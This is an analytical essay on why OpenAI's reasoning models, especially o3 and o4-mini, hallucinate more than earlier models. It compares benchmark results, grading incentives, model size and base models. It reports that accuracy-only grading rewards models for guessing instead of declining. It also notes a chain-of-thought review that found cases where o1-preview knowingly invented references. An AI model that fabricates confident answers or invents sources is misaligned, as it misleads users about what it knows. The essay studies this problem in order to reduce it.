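Facts that follow no pattern are especially hard to classify. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could fix this by teaching the model to say "I don't know", but the authors argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages that answer. They prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer, because at least one specific answer always has some chance of being right.

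"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models that have the same knowledge. Model A declines to answer when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. When only correct answers earn credit, B scores higher, even though A never hallucinates. The paper also reviews ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the other, WildBench, gives partial credit at most.

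In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues test how this affects a developer's choices. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and counted the question as declined if the same model judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced all four models' errors, but also their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. They propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rules for errors and non-answers in the question itself.

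The argument gives a reason for models to guess, but it doesn't explain why o3 hallucinated more than o1, because the same leaderboards existed when OpenAI trained o1. If grading is behind the rise, its influence must have grown between the two models, for example through more reinforcement learning on tasks graded this way. Accuracy-based leaderboards also don't force a developer to build a model that guesses, since OpenAI's later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of the questions in SimpleQA.

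OpenAI concedes in its post on the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A leaderboard can influence which version a developer releases, but a test's scoring changes the model itself only when it is used as a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this happening when a developer uses a benchmark such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as the reward in reinforcement learning. A response without a matching number then earns nothing, even if it was sensible to decline.

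The same paper notes that the incentive to guess is weaker for open-ended questions than for multiple choice. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time when there are four options, but almost never when the answer is a name. A reward for correct answers would therefore do little to encourage wild guesses about obscure people, but much more to encourage guesses from partial knowledge. Of o3's net extra answers, 41% were correct, so they look more like guesses from partial knowledge.

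Another objection concerns the proposed remedy. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The models still answered almost every question. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. On the difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%, and its decisions to answer or decline were the right ones for its reported confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling it to use its confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

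Kalai and colleagues got a somewhat different result, with all four of their models declining more often as the stated threshold rose. But the models still answered too often, and without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The experiments used different models, questions and wording, so it's hard to say why the stated threshold affected the models in one study and had almost no effect in the other. In both studies, stating the penalty at test time did not undo the models' strong tendency to answer, and changing that tendency probably takes training.

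Wei Xing raises a commercial objection in Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, arguing that users want confident answers to any question and that companies have little incentive to make their models hold back. If he is right, a developer might train a model to answer more readily even if every benchmark penalized errors. This matters for o3 because training a model to please users and teaching it to reason are usually separate parts of post-training.

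### Is readiness to answer a mediator or a confound?

If the reinforcement learning recipe made o3 more likely to answer, that change is a mediator of the recipe's effect. Comparing the models only on the share of their answers that are wrong would then leave out about 7 to 10 points of that effect.

If o3's greater willingness to answer came from another stage of post-training or a different test prompt, it is a confound, and the recipe could explain very little once it is removed. If o3 kept o1's answers and only added more, as in the first example above, answering more would account for all 17 points, including the rise in the share of answers that were wrong.

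There is some evidence that a training recipe can have this effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning directly shifts the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. A recipe could also work indirectly, by teaching a model to think for longer. Zhao and colleagues increased the amount of thinking done by 14 reasoning models without web access. The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

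The model's reasoning suggests how this happens. In one example, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, inventing supporting details as it reasoned, and the date was wrong. More thinking doesn't always have this effect. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less when it thought for longer, mostly because it declined to answer more often, and o4-mini showed no consistent trend.

Thinking time would be a mediator if reinforcement learning taught o3 to think for longer than o1, and a confound if OpenAI ran the two models at different effort settings.

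The evidence that a prompt alone could produce the difference between o1 and o3 is at least as strong. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA unanswered when they gave it only the question. When they also told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it left 1.5% unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its hallucination rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Zhao and colleagues told the same model to answer only if it was sure, and it declined more than 80% of the time. These changes are far larger than the 29-point difference between o1 and o3, and they involved no training.

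OpenAI presumably used the same prompt for every model in the April card, though it doesn't say so. That would make a changed prompt less likely than a change in post-training, but it is still unclear which one explains the difference in readiness to answer. The training recipe could therefore explain all, some or none of the PersonQA gap, even before considering factors such as the base model.

### What would tell them apart

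The simplest test would be to give o1 and o3 the same prompt and effort setting, and tell both to guess when unsure. If o1 then matched o3's scores, the two models would have similar knowledge and differ mainly in how readily they answer. The replies would also show how many correct answers o1 could have given to questions it had declined, which the published totals can't show.

A more detailed test could separate a lower bar for answering from inflated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, show how to do this. They gave models 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form, first without an option to decline and then with one. From the first round they took each model's confidence in its chosen answer. They then fitted the curve

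probability of declining = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the β's are constants estimated from the data. The model's threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or decline. For a question of given difficulty, that is −(β₀ + β_D × difficulty) / β_C.

In one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. The model declined to answer less often when they boosted this activity and more often when they suppressed it. So confidence affects whether a model answers, at least in Gemma.

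If o3 has a lower threshold for answering, it would answer at confidence levels where o1 declines. If its confidence is inflated, it would be more certain than o1 about the same questions without being right more often. Researchers without access to the models' internal probabilities could test this with a method from OpenAI's SimpleQA post, asking each model the same question 100 times and counting how often each answer comes up. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right.

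The result would also help identify the cause. A prompt that encourages guessing should lower the threshold for answering, but it would not make o3 more confident than o1 if both got the same prompt. Inflated confidence under identical prompts would therefore point to training or the base model, though it wouldn't show which stage of training was responsible.

OpenAI could also check the models' reasoning on PersonQA to see whether o3 knowingly guessed more often than o1. It did a similar check for the December 2024 card, using GPT-4o to review about 100,000 of o1-preview's chains of thought for deception. GPT-4o flagged 43 in which o1-preview had made something up and seemed to know it, mostly when a user asked for references the model couldn't look up.

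The most direct evidence would come from checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI has some of these, since its April card describes giving earlier checkpoints of o3 to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI could run PersonQA with the same prompt on checkpoints from before, during and after o3's reinforcement learning. Readiness to answer would be a mediator if the share of non-answers fell while the model was learning to reason, and a confound if that share fell in a separate stage of post-training.

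## Small models from o1-mini to gpt-oss

o4-mini had the highest hallucination rates in the April 2025 card, and OpenAI put its PersonQA result down to the limited knowledge of small models. Researchers have good evidence that smaller models do know fewer facts. But a model that lacks a fact can either guess or decline, and OpenAI's small models differ greatly in which they do.

### How knowledge grows with size

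A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Without web search, the facts a model uses must be stored in those parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. Better training can't reduce that by much, because a model can't infer the year from other facts.

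Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on a model's size and on how much people have written about a topic. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of publications to some with fewer than 50. An automated system then checked the references against sources such as Google Scholar. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

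quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the accuracy of the references, P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is again the logistic function. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within individual model families. In the Llama family, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. Ten times as many publications on a topic added only about 0.08.

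Smith and colleagues asked for only the list, so the models had little opportunity to decline, and they produced 98% of the requested references. Under those conditions, a smaller model makes more false statements, as OpenAI assumes in its explanation.

The same paper offers a possible reason why smaller models lose rare facts first. In this account, the model represents each fact as a direction in a space with N dimensions. It learns far more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and recalling one fact picks up interference from the others. The typical overlap between two facts is about 1/√N, so cutting N to a quarter doubles it. The model recalls a fact only if the fact's signal exceeds the interference, and repetition in the training text strengthens that signal. Facts that seldom appeared in training have the weakest signals, so they are lost first as N shrinks. The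 results fit this account, but other accounts could fit them too.

Li found a similar pattern with a test of 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Level 1 includes the capital of Norway, and level 5 includes the founding year of Eliot, Maine. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The table shows the results for some of OpenAI's models.

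| Model | All seven levels | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.9% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 82% | 48% |
| o1 | 73.6% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 100% | 96% | 82% | 43% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 97% | 85% | 63% | 31% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 99% | 89% | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.5% | 99% | 64% | 26% | 7% | 6% |

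o4-mini nearly matches o3 up to level 3 but answers only about half as many questions correctly at level 5. The design of the test produces some of this pattern, because Li set the levels by checking which of six reference models, ordered by capability, could answer each question. None of the six came from OpenAI, though, so the gap between o3 and o4-mini is a real finding.

A model can fail to answer a question because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates these two causes. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cuts the share of unstored facts from 85% to 23%. The largest models, such as GPT-5, have stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, yet they fail to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answer directly and 11% to 12% when they think first. Some of o4-mini's wrong answers may therefore concern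 facts that are stored in its parameters. Size still limits what o4-mini can answer, but perhaps not only by limiting what it stores.

### Why facts about people are hard

Most people appear in very little text. Li tested how this affects recognition with 345 questions about computer scientists, asking for each one's field and an associated paper, system, institution or co-author. On average, 7% of models recognized a researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized one with 10,000 or more. Models recognized researchers with common East Asian names about half as often as those with unusual names, even after Li accounted for citations.

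A model may not know a particular detail about a famous subject. For the best-documented institutions and places in Li's test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. The same is probably true of a politician's birthplace.

Dates are also easy to guess at, since any plausible year looks like an answer. Models got 37% to 47% of Li's questions about years wrong, compared with less than 1% of those about capitals. Capitals are easier, so the difference isn't all due to guessing. PersonQA probably contains many details of this kind, though OpenAI hasn't described how well known the people in it are.

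### The case for OpenAI's explanation

A model that knows fewer facts misses more questions, and each miss is a chance to guess. Counting both wrong answers and non-answers as misses,

hallucination rate = (1 − accuracy) × share of misses answered wrongly

The term 1 − accuracy mostly reflects gaps in a model's knowledge, while the share of misses answered wrongly reflects how often it guesses instead of abstaining when it lacks the answer.

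On PersonQA, o3 failed to give the correct answer to 41% of the questions, and it answered 80% of those wrongly instead of declining. o4-mini failed on 64% and answered 75% of those wrongly, so it was slightly less likely to guess than o3. If it had guessed at o3's rate, its hallucination rate would have been about 52% instead of 48%. Its lower accuracy is therefore enough to explain the whole 15-point gap in hallucination rate between the two models. On SimpleQA, where both models answered almost every question, o4-mini's share of correct answers was 29 points lower than o3's, and its share of wrong answers was 28 points higher.

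Other pairs of models support OpenAI's claim too. Each pair in the table consists of a larger and a smaller model from the same system card, so OpenAI probably tested both in the same way.

| Larger and smaller model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 50% → 28% | 30% → 52% | 38% → 9% | 61% → 90% |
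| o1 and o1-mini | 55% → 20% | 20% → 27% | 47% → 7% | 44% → 60% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 59% → 36% | 33% → 48% | 49% → 20% | 51% → 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 29.8% → 15.5% | 49.1% → 53.2% | 16.8% → 6.7% | 78.2% → 91.4% |

The smaller model has the higher hallucination rate in all four pairs, on both tests. But a larger loss of accuracy doesn't always come with a larger increase in hallucination rate. On PersonQA, o1-mini's accuracy is 35 points below o1's, but its hallucination rate is only 7 points higher. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy is 22 points below GPT-4o's, and its hallucination rate is 22 points higher.

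The explanation also works much less well for the comparison with o1. In the April card, OpenAI said that o4-mini did worse than both o1 and o3 because it is smaller. But o1 gave wrong answers to only 30% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A model with o4-mini's accuracy and o1's readiness to guess would have a hallucination rate of 19%, 3 points above o1's. If we change readiness to guess first and accuracy second, accuracy accounts for 8 points. Either way, most of the 32-point gap between o1 and o4-mini comes from o4-mini guessing where o1 would have declined.

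### Why o1-mini and o3-mini gave fewer false answers

The results of OpenAI's earlier small models are harder to explain by size. Both o1-mini and o3-mini answered fewer PersonQA questions correctly than o4-mini, so they had more chances to hallucinate, yet they gave far fewer wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Share of misses answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 20% | 27% | 53% | 34% |
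| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 52% | 20% | 72% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| o4-mini, August 2025 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |

o3-mini's hallucination rate is even slightly below the 16% that OpenAI reported for the much more knowledgeable o1 in April. If o3-mini had guessed as readily as o4-mini did that month, its rate would have been about 59%. If o4-mini had been as reluctant to guess as o3-mini, its rate would have been about 12%. The scores come from different cards, and the rerun of o4-mini shows how far such scores can move. But even the August version of o4-mini gave wrong answers to a much larger share of its misses than o1-mini or o3-mini did.

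Accuracy can understate what a cautious model knows, since declining a question counts against accuracy even if the model could have answered it. The effect can be large. Li found that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that it refused 85% of the level 5 questions, compared with 15% for the older model. o1-mini and o3-mini might likewise have been able to answer some of the PersonQA questions they declined.

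SimpleQA results suggest that o1-mini and o3-mini do have less factual knowledge than o4-mini. o3-mini answered nearly every question, so declining to answer can hardly have lowered its score, yet it got just 15% right compared with o4-mini's 20%. o1-mini declined a third of the questions, but about 90% of the answers it did give were wrong, so it is unlikely that it could have answered many of the others correctly.

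A model's size, then, limits its accuracy, and its accuracy limits its hallucination rate, because a question it answers correctly can't also count as a hallucination. GPT-4.5, a very large model, answered 78% of PersonQA correctly, so its hallucination rate could not have exceeded 22%. o3-mini answered only about 22% correctly, so its limit was 78%. How close a model comes to its limit depends on how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

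OpenAI's account of o4-mini explains why it misses more questions than o3, but not why it gives so many more wrong answers than o3-mini. The scores also don't show whether o3-mini declined to answer because it was unsure or because it tended to avoid questions about people.

### The two gpt-oss models

OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of its o-series models, so nobody outside the company can plot their hallucination rates against size. In its system cards for o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI describes o1-mini and o3-mini as faster models that are especially good at coding, without giving a parameter count. In August, it said the gpt-oss models did worse than o4-mini because smaller models know less than "larger frontier models", which implies that o4-mini is larger than gpt-oss-120b.

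Li estimates a model's size from its factual accuracy, and gets about 2.1 trillion parameters for o3, with a range of 650 billion to 6.7 trillion. The same formula gives roughly 370 billion for o4-mini and 60 billion for o3-mini, with a similar margin of error. These estimates can't test OpenAI's explanation, because Li assumes that knowledge depends on size. They would also be too low for a model that declines questions it could have answered.

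The two gpt-oss models come closest to a controlled comparison. OpenAI gives their sizes as 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. They share a tokenizer and have the same general design. OpenAI post-trained both with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it used for o3 and tested both without web access.

gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but the two differ much less in computation per token. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and the smaller one 3.6 billion. Factual knowledge seems to depend mainly on total parameters. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the parameters in use.

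On PersonQA, the smaller model got about half as many questions right as the larger one (15.5% instead of 29.8%), but its hallucination rate was only slightly higher (53.2% instead of 49.1%) because most of the drop in correct answers was offset by more non-answers. On SimpleQA, the smaller model declined to answer less often than the larger one, so its hallucination rate rose by more (from 78.2% to 91.4%) than its accuracy fell (from 16.8% to 6.7%).

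The formula for misses can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of readiness to guess. If gpt-oss-20b had kept its own accuracy but guessed as readily as gpt-oss-120b, its hallucination rate would have been 59% on PersonQA and 88% on SimpleQA. Its lower accuracy alone would therefore have added about 10 points on each test. But gpt-oss-20b guessed less readily on PersonQA, which lowered its rate by 6 points, and more readily on SimpleQA, which raised it by 4.

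The 4-point rise on PersonQA could also be due to chance. With 500 questions, the rise would be about 1.3 standard errors, while the fall in accuracy would be more than five standard errors. The 13-point rise on SimpleQA is far too large to be due to chance.

Size isn't the only difference between the two models, however:

- Training compute. OpenAI spent 2.1 million hours of processor time (on NVIDIA H100 chips) training the larger model and almost ten times less on the smaller one. The computation per token differs by a factor of only about 1.4, so OpenAI may have trained the larger model on several times as much text. If so, some of its extra knowledge comes from seeing facts more often, not from having more room to store them.
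- Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI doesn't mention it in describing how it trained gpt-oss. If it did distill either model from a larger one, the small model might have learned to answer questions that only its teacher knew the answers to. The same could be true of o4-mini.
- Shape. The larger model has 36 layers and the smaller one 24, and it has four times as many experts in each layer.

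Size also affects hallucination rates less than thinking time does. Varying thinking time raised gpt-oss-20b's SimpleQA hallucination rate by 25 points in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, almost twice the difference between the two gpt-oss models in OpenAI's test.

### Does size predict hallucination in other companies' models?

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure knowledge and guessing separately (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It defines accuracy as OpenAI does, but its hallucination rate is the share of misses that are wrong answers, where misses also include partially correct answers and declined questions. Knowing less doesn't worsen a small model's rate as long as the model declines the same share of the questions it misses. Whether smaller models "hallucinate more" therefore depends partly on the denominator. By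 this definition, o4-mini's April rate on PersonQA (75%) is lower than o3's (80%), the reverse of OpenAI's ranking.

The benchmark's questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models get no web access, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published sizes, accuracy clearly rises with parameter count, but larger models don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the same pattern and uses it to explain why Google's Gemini 3 Pro is very accurate but hallucinates often.

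Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, shows how much the two measures can differ. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%. Under OpenAI's definition, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, the rates are about 22% for Haiku and about 49% for GPT-5.

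Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of those two models, so Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) uses an example from models with downloadable weights. Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%, one of the lowest at the time. That rate put it ahead of larger versions of Kimi K2 on the benchmark's main score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

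Li calculated a similar rate for the three most obscure levels of questions, dividing wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals. The rate varied more by developer and model generation than by size. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini both scored 98% to 99%, while the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, released a few months later, scored 3% to 4%. Google's small Gemma models scored 89% to 97%, and Anthropic's models averaged 11%. Many of the questions invited the model to say if it didn't know, so prompts that demanded an answer don't fully explain the high rates.

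Small models can therefore be very cautious, and a developer can change how readily they guess within one generation. This weakens the argument that o4-mini's size made its hallucination rate inevitable, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

In the latest results, high accuracy still doesn't imply a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had begun to answer correctly, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon follows at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its main score of 46 means it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly, or about 69% of those it didn't answer correctly.

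## The base models under o1 and o3

OpenAI doesn't name the base models under o1 and o3 in its system cards, and outside analysts disagree about whether the two models share one. A model gets most of its factual knowledge from its base, as well as its estimates of which answers are likely, and reinforcement learning on math problems won't supply a missing fact. If o1 and o3 have different bases, the difference in their hallucination rates combines the effects of the base and the reinforcement learning recipe.

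The candidate base models go by the names of OpenAI's chat models. Saying that o1 is based on GPT-4o means that OpenAI started o1's reasoning training from GPT-4o's base model, or from something close to it.

### Two accounts of o3

In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project's best guess is that o1 is based on GPT-4o, and the released o3 on GPT-4.1, a chat model from the same month as that o3. The group thinks the o3 that OpenAI previewed in December 2024 was a different model, based on GPT-4o.

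There is good evidence that OpenAI had two versions of o3. The organization behind ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, confirmed that the public o3 differs from the one it tested in December. The base models are unconfirmed. The group inferred them from knowledge cutoffs (the date a model's training text ends) and from the prices OpenAI charges developers. The group also considered GPT-4.5 as the base of the December version, but thought this less likely.

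Kourabi and Patel (2026) state that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o as their base. Their article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, uses this as an example of how far post-training can take an old base model. They may have inside sources, but they give no evidence for the claim, so readers can't check it.

Prices aren't enough to determine whether o1 and o3 share a base model. Larger models cost more to run, so similar prices suggest similar sizes, but two different base models can be the same size. Price is also only a rough guide to size. GPT-4.5's output cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but AI Futures Project estimates that GPT-4.5 is only about 5 times as large.

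### What the cutoffs show

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a programming benchmark, lists cutoffs for several of OpenAI's models.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | September 30, 2023 |
| o3-mini | September 30, 2023 |
| GPT-4.1 | May 31, 2024 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | May 31, 2024 |
| o4-mini | May 31, 2024 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives a "refreshed" knowledge cutoff of June 2024 for the GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI lists the same cutoff for o3, which is a main reason for thinking that o3 was built on GPT-4.1. AI Futures Project doubts that post-training can move a cutoff. If that's right, a reasoning model with a later cutoff than GPT-4o must have had additional training on newer text.

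OpenAI's paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that o3's training data changed during development. OpenAI tested o1 and an early checkpoint of o3 on programming contests from December 2023 onward, chosen because they took place after the models' training data ended. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, held in September 2024, it used a later version of o3 with "additional fresher training data", which also had a cutoff before the competition.

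So o3 began with data that ended in 2023, as o1's did, and OpenAI later gave it newer data. This fits the idea that there were two versions of o3 with different base models. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it added the newer data during pretraining or at a later stage, and the paper doesn't mention GPT-4.1.

The same paper attributes o3's improvement over o1 in programming to "further RL training". That could mean that o3 started from o1's base model, or even from o1 itself. OpenAI had already made o1-ioi, a version of o1 for the Olympiad, by resuming reinforcement learning from an o1 checkpoint. The phrase could also mean only that o3 got more reinforcement learning than o1, whatever its base model was.

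### Is GPT-4.1 an updated GPT-4o?

Both accounts could be largely right if GPT-4.1 is an updated GPT-4o. Michelle Pokrass led post-training research for GPT-4.1 at OpenAI. According to a TubeGraph summary of a 2025 interview, she said that the standard GPT-4.1 got a "mid-train", or freshness update, while the mini and nano versions were new pretraining runs. Mid-training is further training on text between the main pretraining run and post-training. Pokrass didn't name the model that OpenAI updated, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

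An experiment on subliminal learning supports the same conclusion. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats, and the student sometimes starts to prefer cats too.

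Cloud and colleagues argue that imitating the teacher pulls the student's parameters toward the teacher's, which passes on the preference only if both models started from nearly the same parameters. The effect therefore usually fails between different models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, since each picked up animal preferences from numbers the other had written. Cloud and colleagues cited the Pokrass interview to explain this, but the experiment is still separate evidence because its result doesn't depend on what Pokrass said.

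The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper studies models with downloadable weights. If the effect depends on the fine-tuning method, a failed transfer is poor evidence that two models are unrelated. Shared pretraining is still a simple explanation for a successful transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

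If this is right, o3 could be built on both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o's pretraining. The remaining disagreement would be partly about what counts as a new base, since AI Futures Project counts an updated model of this kind as effectively one. Cutoffs would also be an unreliable guide to which models share pretraining, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would share theirs despite having different cutoffs. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have the same cutoff but come from different pretraining runs.

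Mid-training could still affect PersonQA scores. It added about eight months of text and may have changed how confidently the model answers questions about people it has learned little about. o3 could also be marked wrong for correct, more recent answers where PersonQA's answer key is out of date, though few of the facts in such a test are likely to have changed in eight months.

The base models of o3-mini and o4-mini probably differ more than those of o1 and o3. If o4-mini was built on GPT-4.1 mini, as AI Futures Project supposes, its base comes from a new pretraining run, while o3-mini has the same knowledge cutoff as GPT-4o. The large rise in PersonQA hallucinations from o3-mini to o4-mini is therefore even weaker evidence about the reinforcement learning recipe than the rise from o1 to o3.

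### The first reasoning models and their chat counterparts

One way to avoid the problem is to compare each reasoning model with the chat model that probably shares its base. Kourabi and Patel agree with AI Futures Project that o1 is built on GPT-4o, and AI Futures Project also pairs o1-mini with GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI reported PersonQA scores for all four models in its December 2024 system card, so differences between cards don't affect the comparison.

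| Chat model and reasoning model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Non-answer share | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 55% | 30% → 20% | 20% → 25% | 38% → 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini | 28% → 20% | 52% → 27% | 20% → 53% | 65% → 57% |

Both reasoning models gave fewer false answers, but in different ways. If GPT-4o had answered as few questions as o1 and kept its own error rate on the questions it answered, its hallucination rate would have been 28%. Answering less therefore explains only about 2 points of the 10-point gap between the two models. The rest comes from o1 being right more often when it answered, as one would expect if thinking helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

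o1-mini improved mostly by holding back. If GPT-4o-mini had answered as few questions as o1-mini, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 52% to about 31% with no change in its error rate. o1-mini also answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini did, so its caution had a cost.

Hallucination rates fell on SimpleQA as well, from 61% for GPT-4o to 44% for o1 and from 90% for GPT-4o-mini to 60% for o1-mini. OpenAI selected most of the questions because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered them incorrectly, which probably exaggerates the drop from GPT-4o to o1.

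If the pairs do share their bases, OpenAI's first round of reasoning training came with fewer false answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning generally makes models hallucinate more. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o went through its own post-training to become a chat model. It compares two kinds of post-training on the same base, and any part of the reasoning models' post-training could have caused their extra non-answers.

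The result also doesn't rule out the later training recipe as a cause, because OpenAI changed a lot between o1 and o3. In its April launch post, OpenAI said it had raised training compute by another order of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that this almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training, not total training compute. On OpenAI's chart, the first version of o1 used about 10,000 times less compute than o3 but still scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult math competition. A model with that little total training compute probably couldn't score that high.

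OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools, and it completely rebuilt the safety training data with new refusal prompts. So even if o1 and o3 have the same base model, comparing them measures the combined effect of several changes. The new refusal training could affect PersonQA scores without changing how the model reasons.

### o3 and GPT-4.1

OpenAI's PersonQA results don't include GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, so the same comparison for o3 and o4-mini has to use SimpleQA. *simple-evals*, a public collection of OpenAI's test code and results, lists all the relevant models' accuracy without tools.

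| Chat model | Accuracy | Reasoning model | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 38.8% | o1 | 42.6% | +3.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.6% | o3 | 49.4% | +7.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | o1-mini | 7.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | o3-mini | 13.4% | +3.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.8% | o4-mini | 20.2% | +3.4 |

The pairings of reasoning models with base models are guesses, and the score for o1 is lower than the 47% in OpenAI's system cards. Even so, the gaps between the small models are similar. o4-mini scores 6.8 points higher than o3-mini, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 7.3 points higher than GPT-4o-mini. A better base model is enough to explain o4-mini's higher score.

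These results don't include hallucination rates, but *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides them for some of the models. The Google researchers removed duplicates from SimpleQA, corrected answers and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the paper's accuracy and attempt rates.

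| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% |

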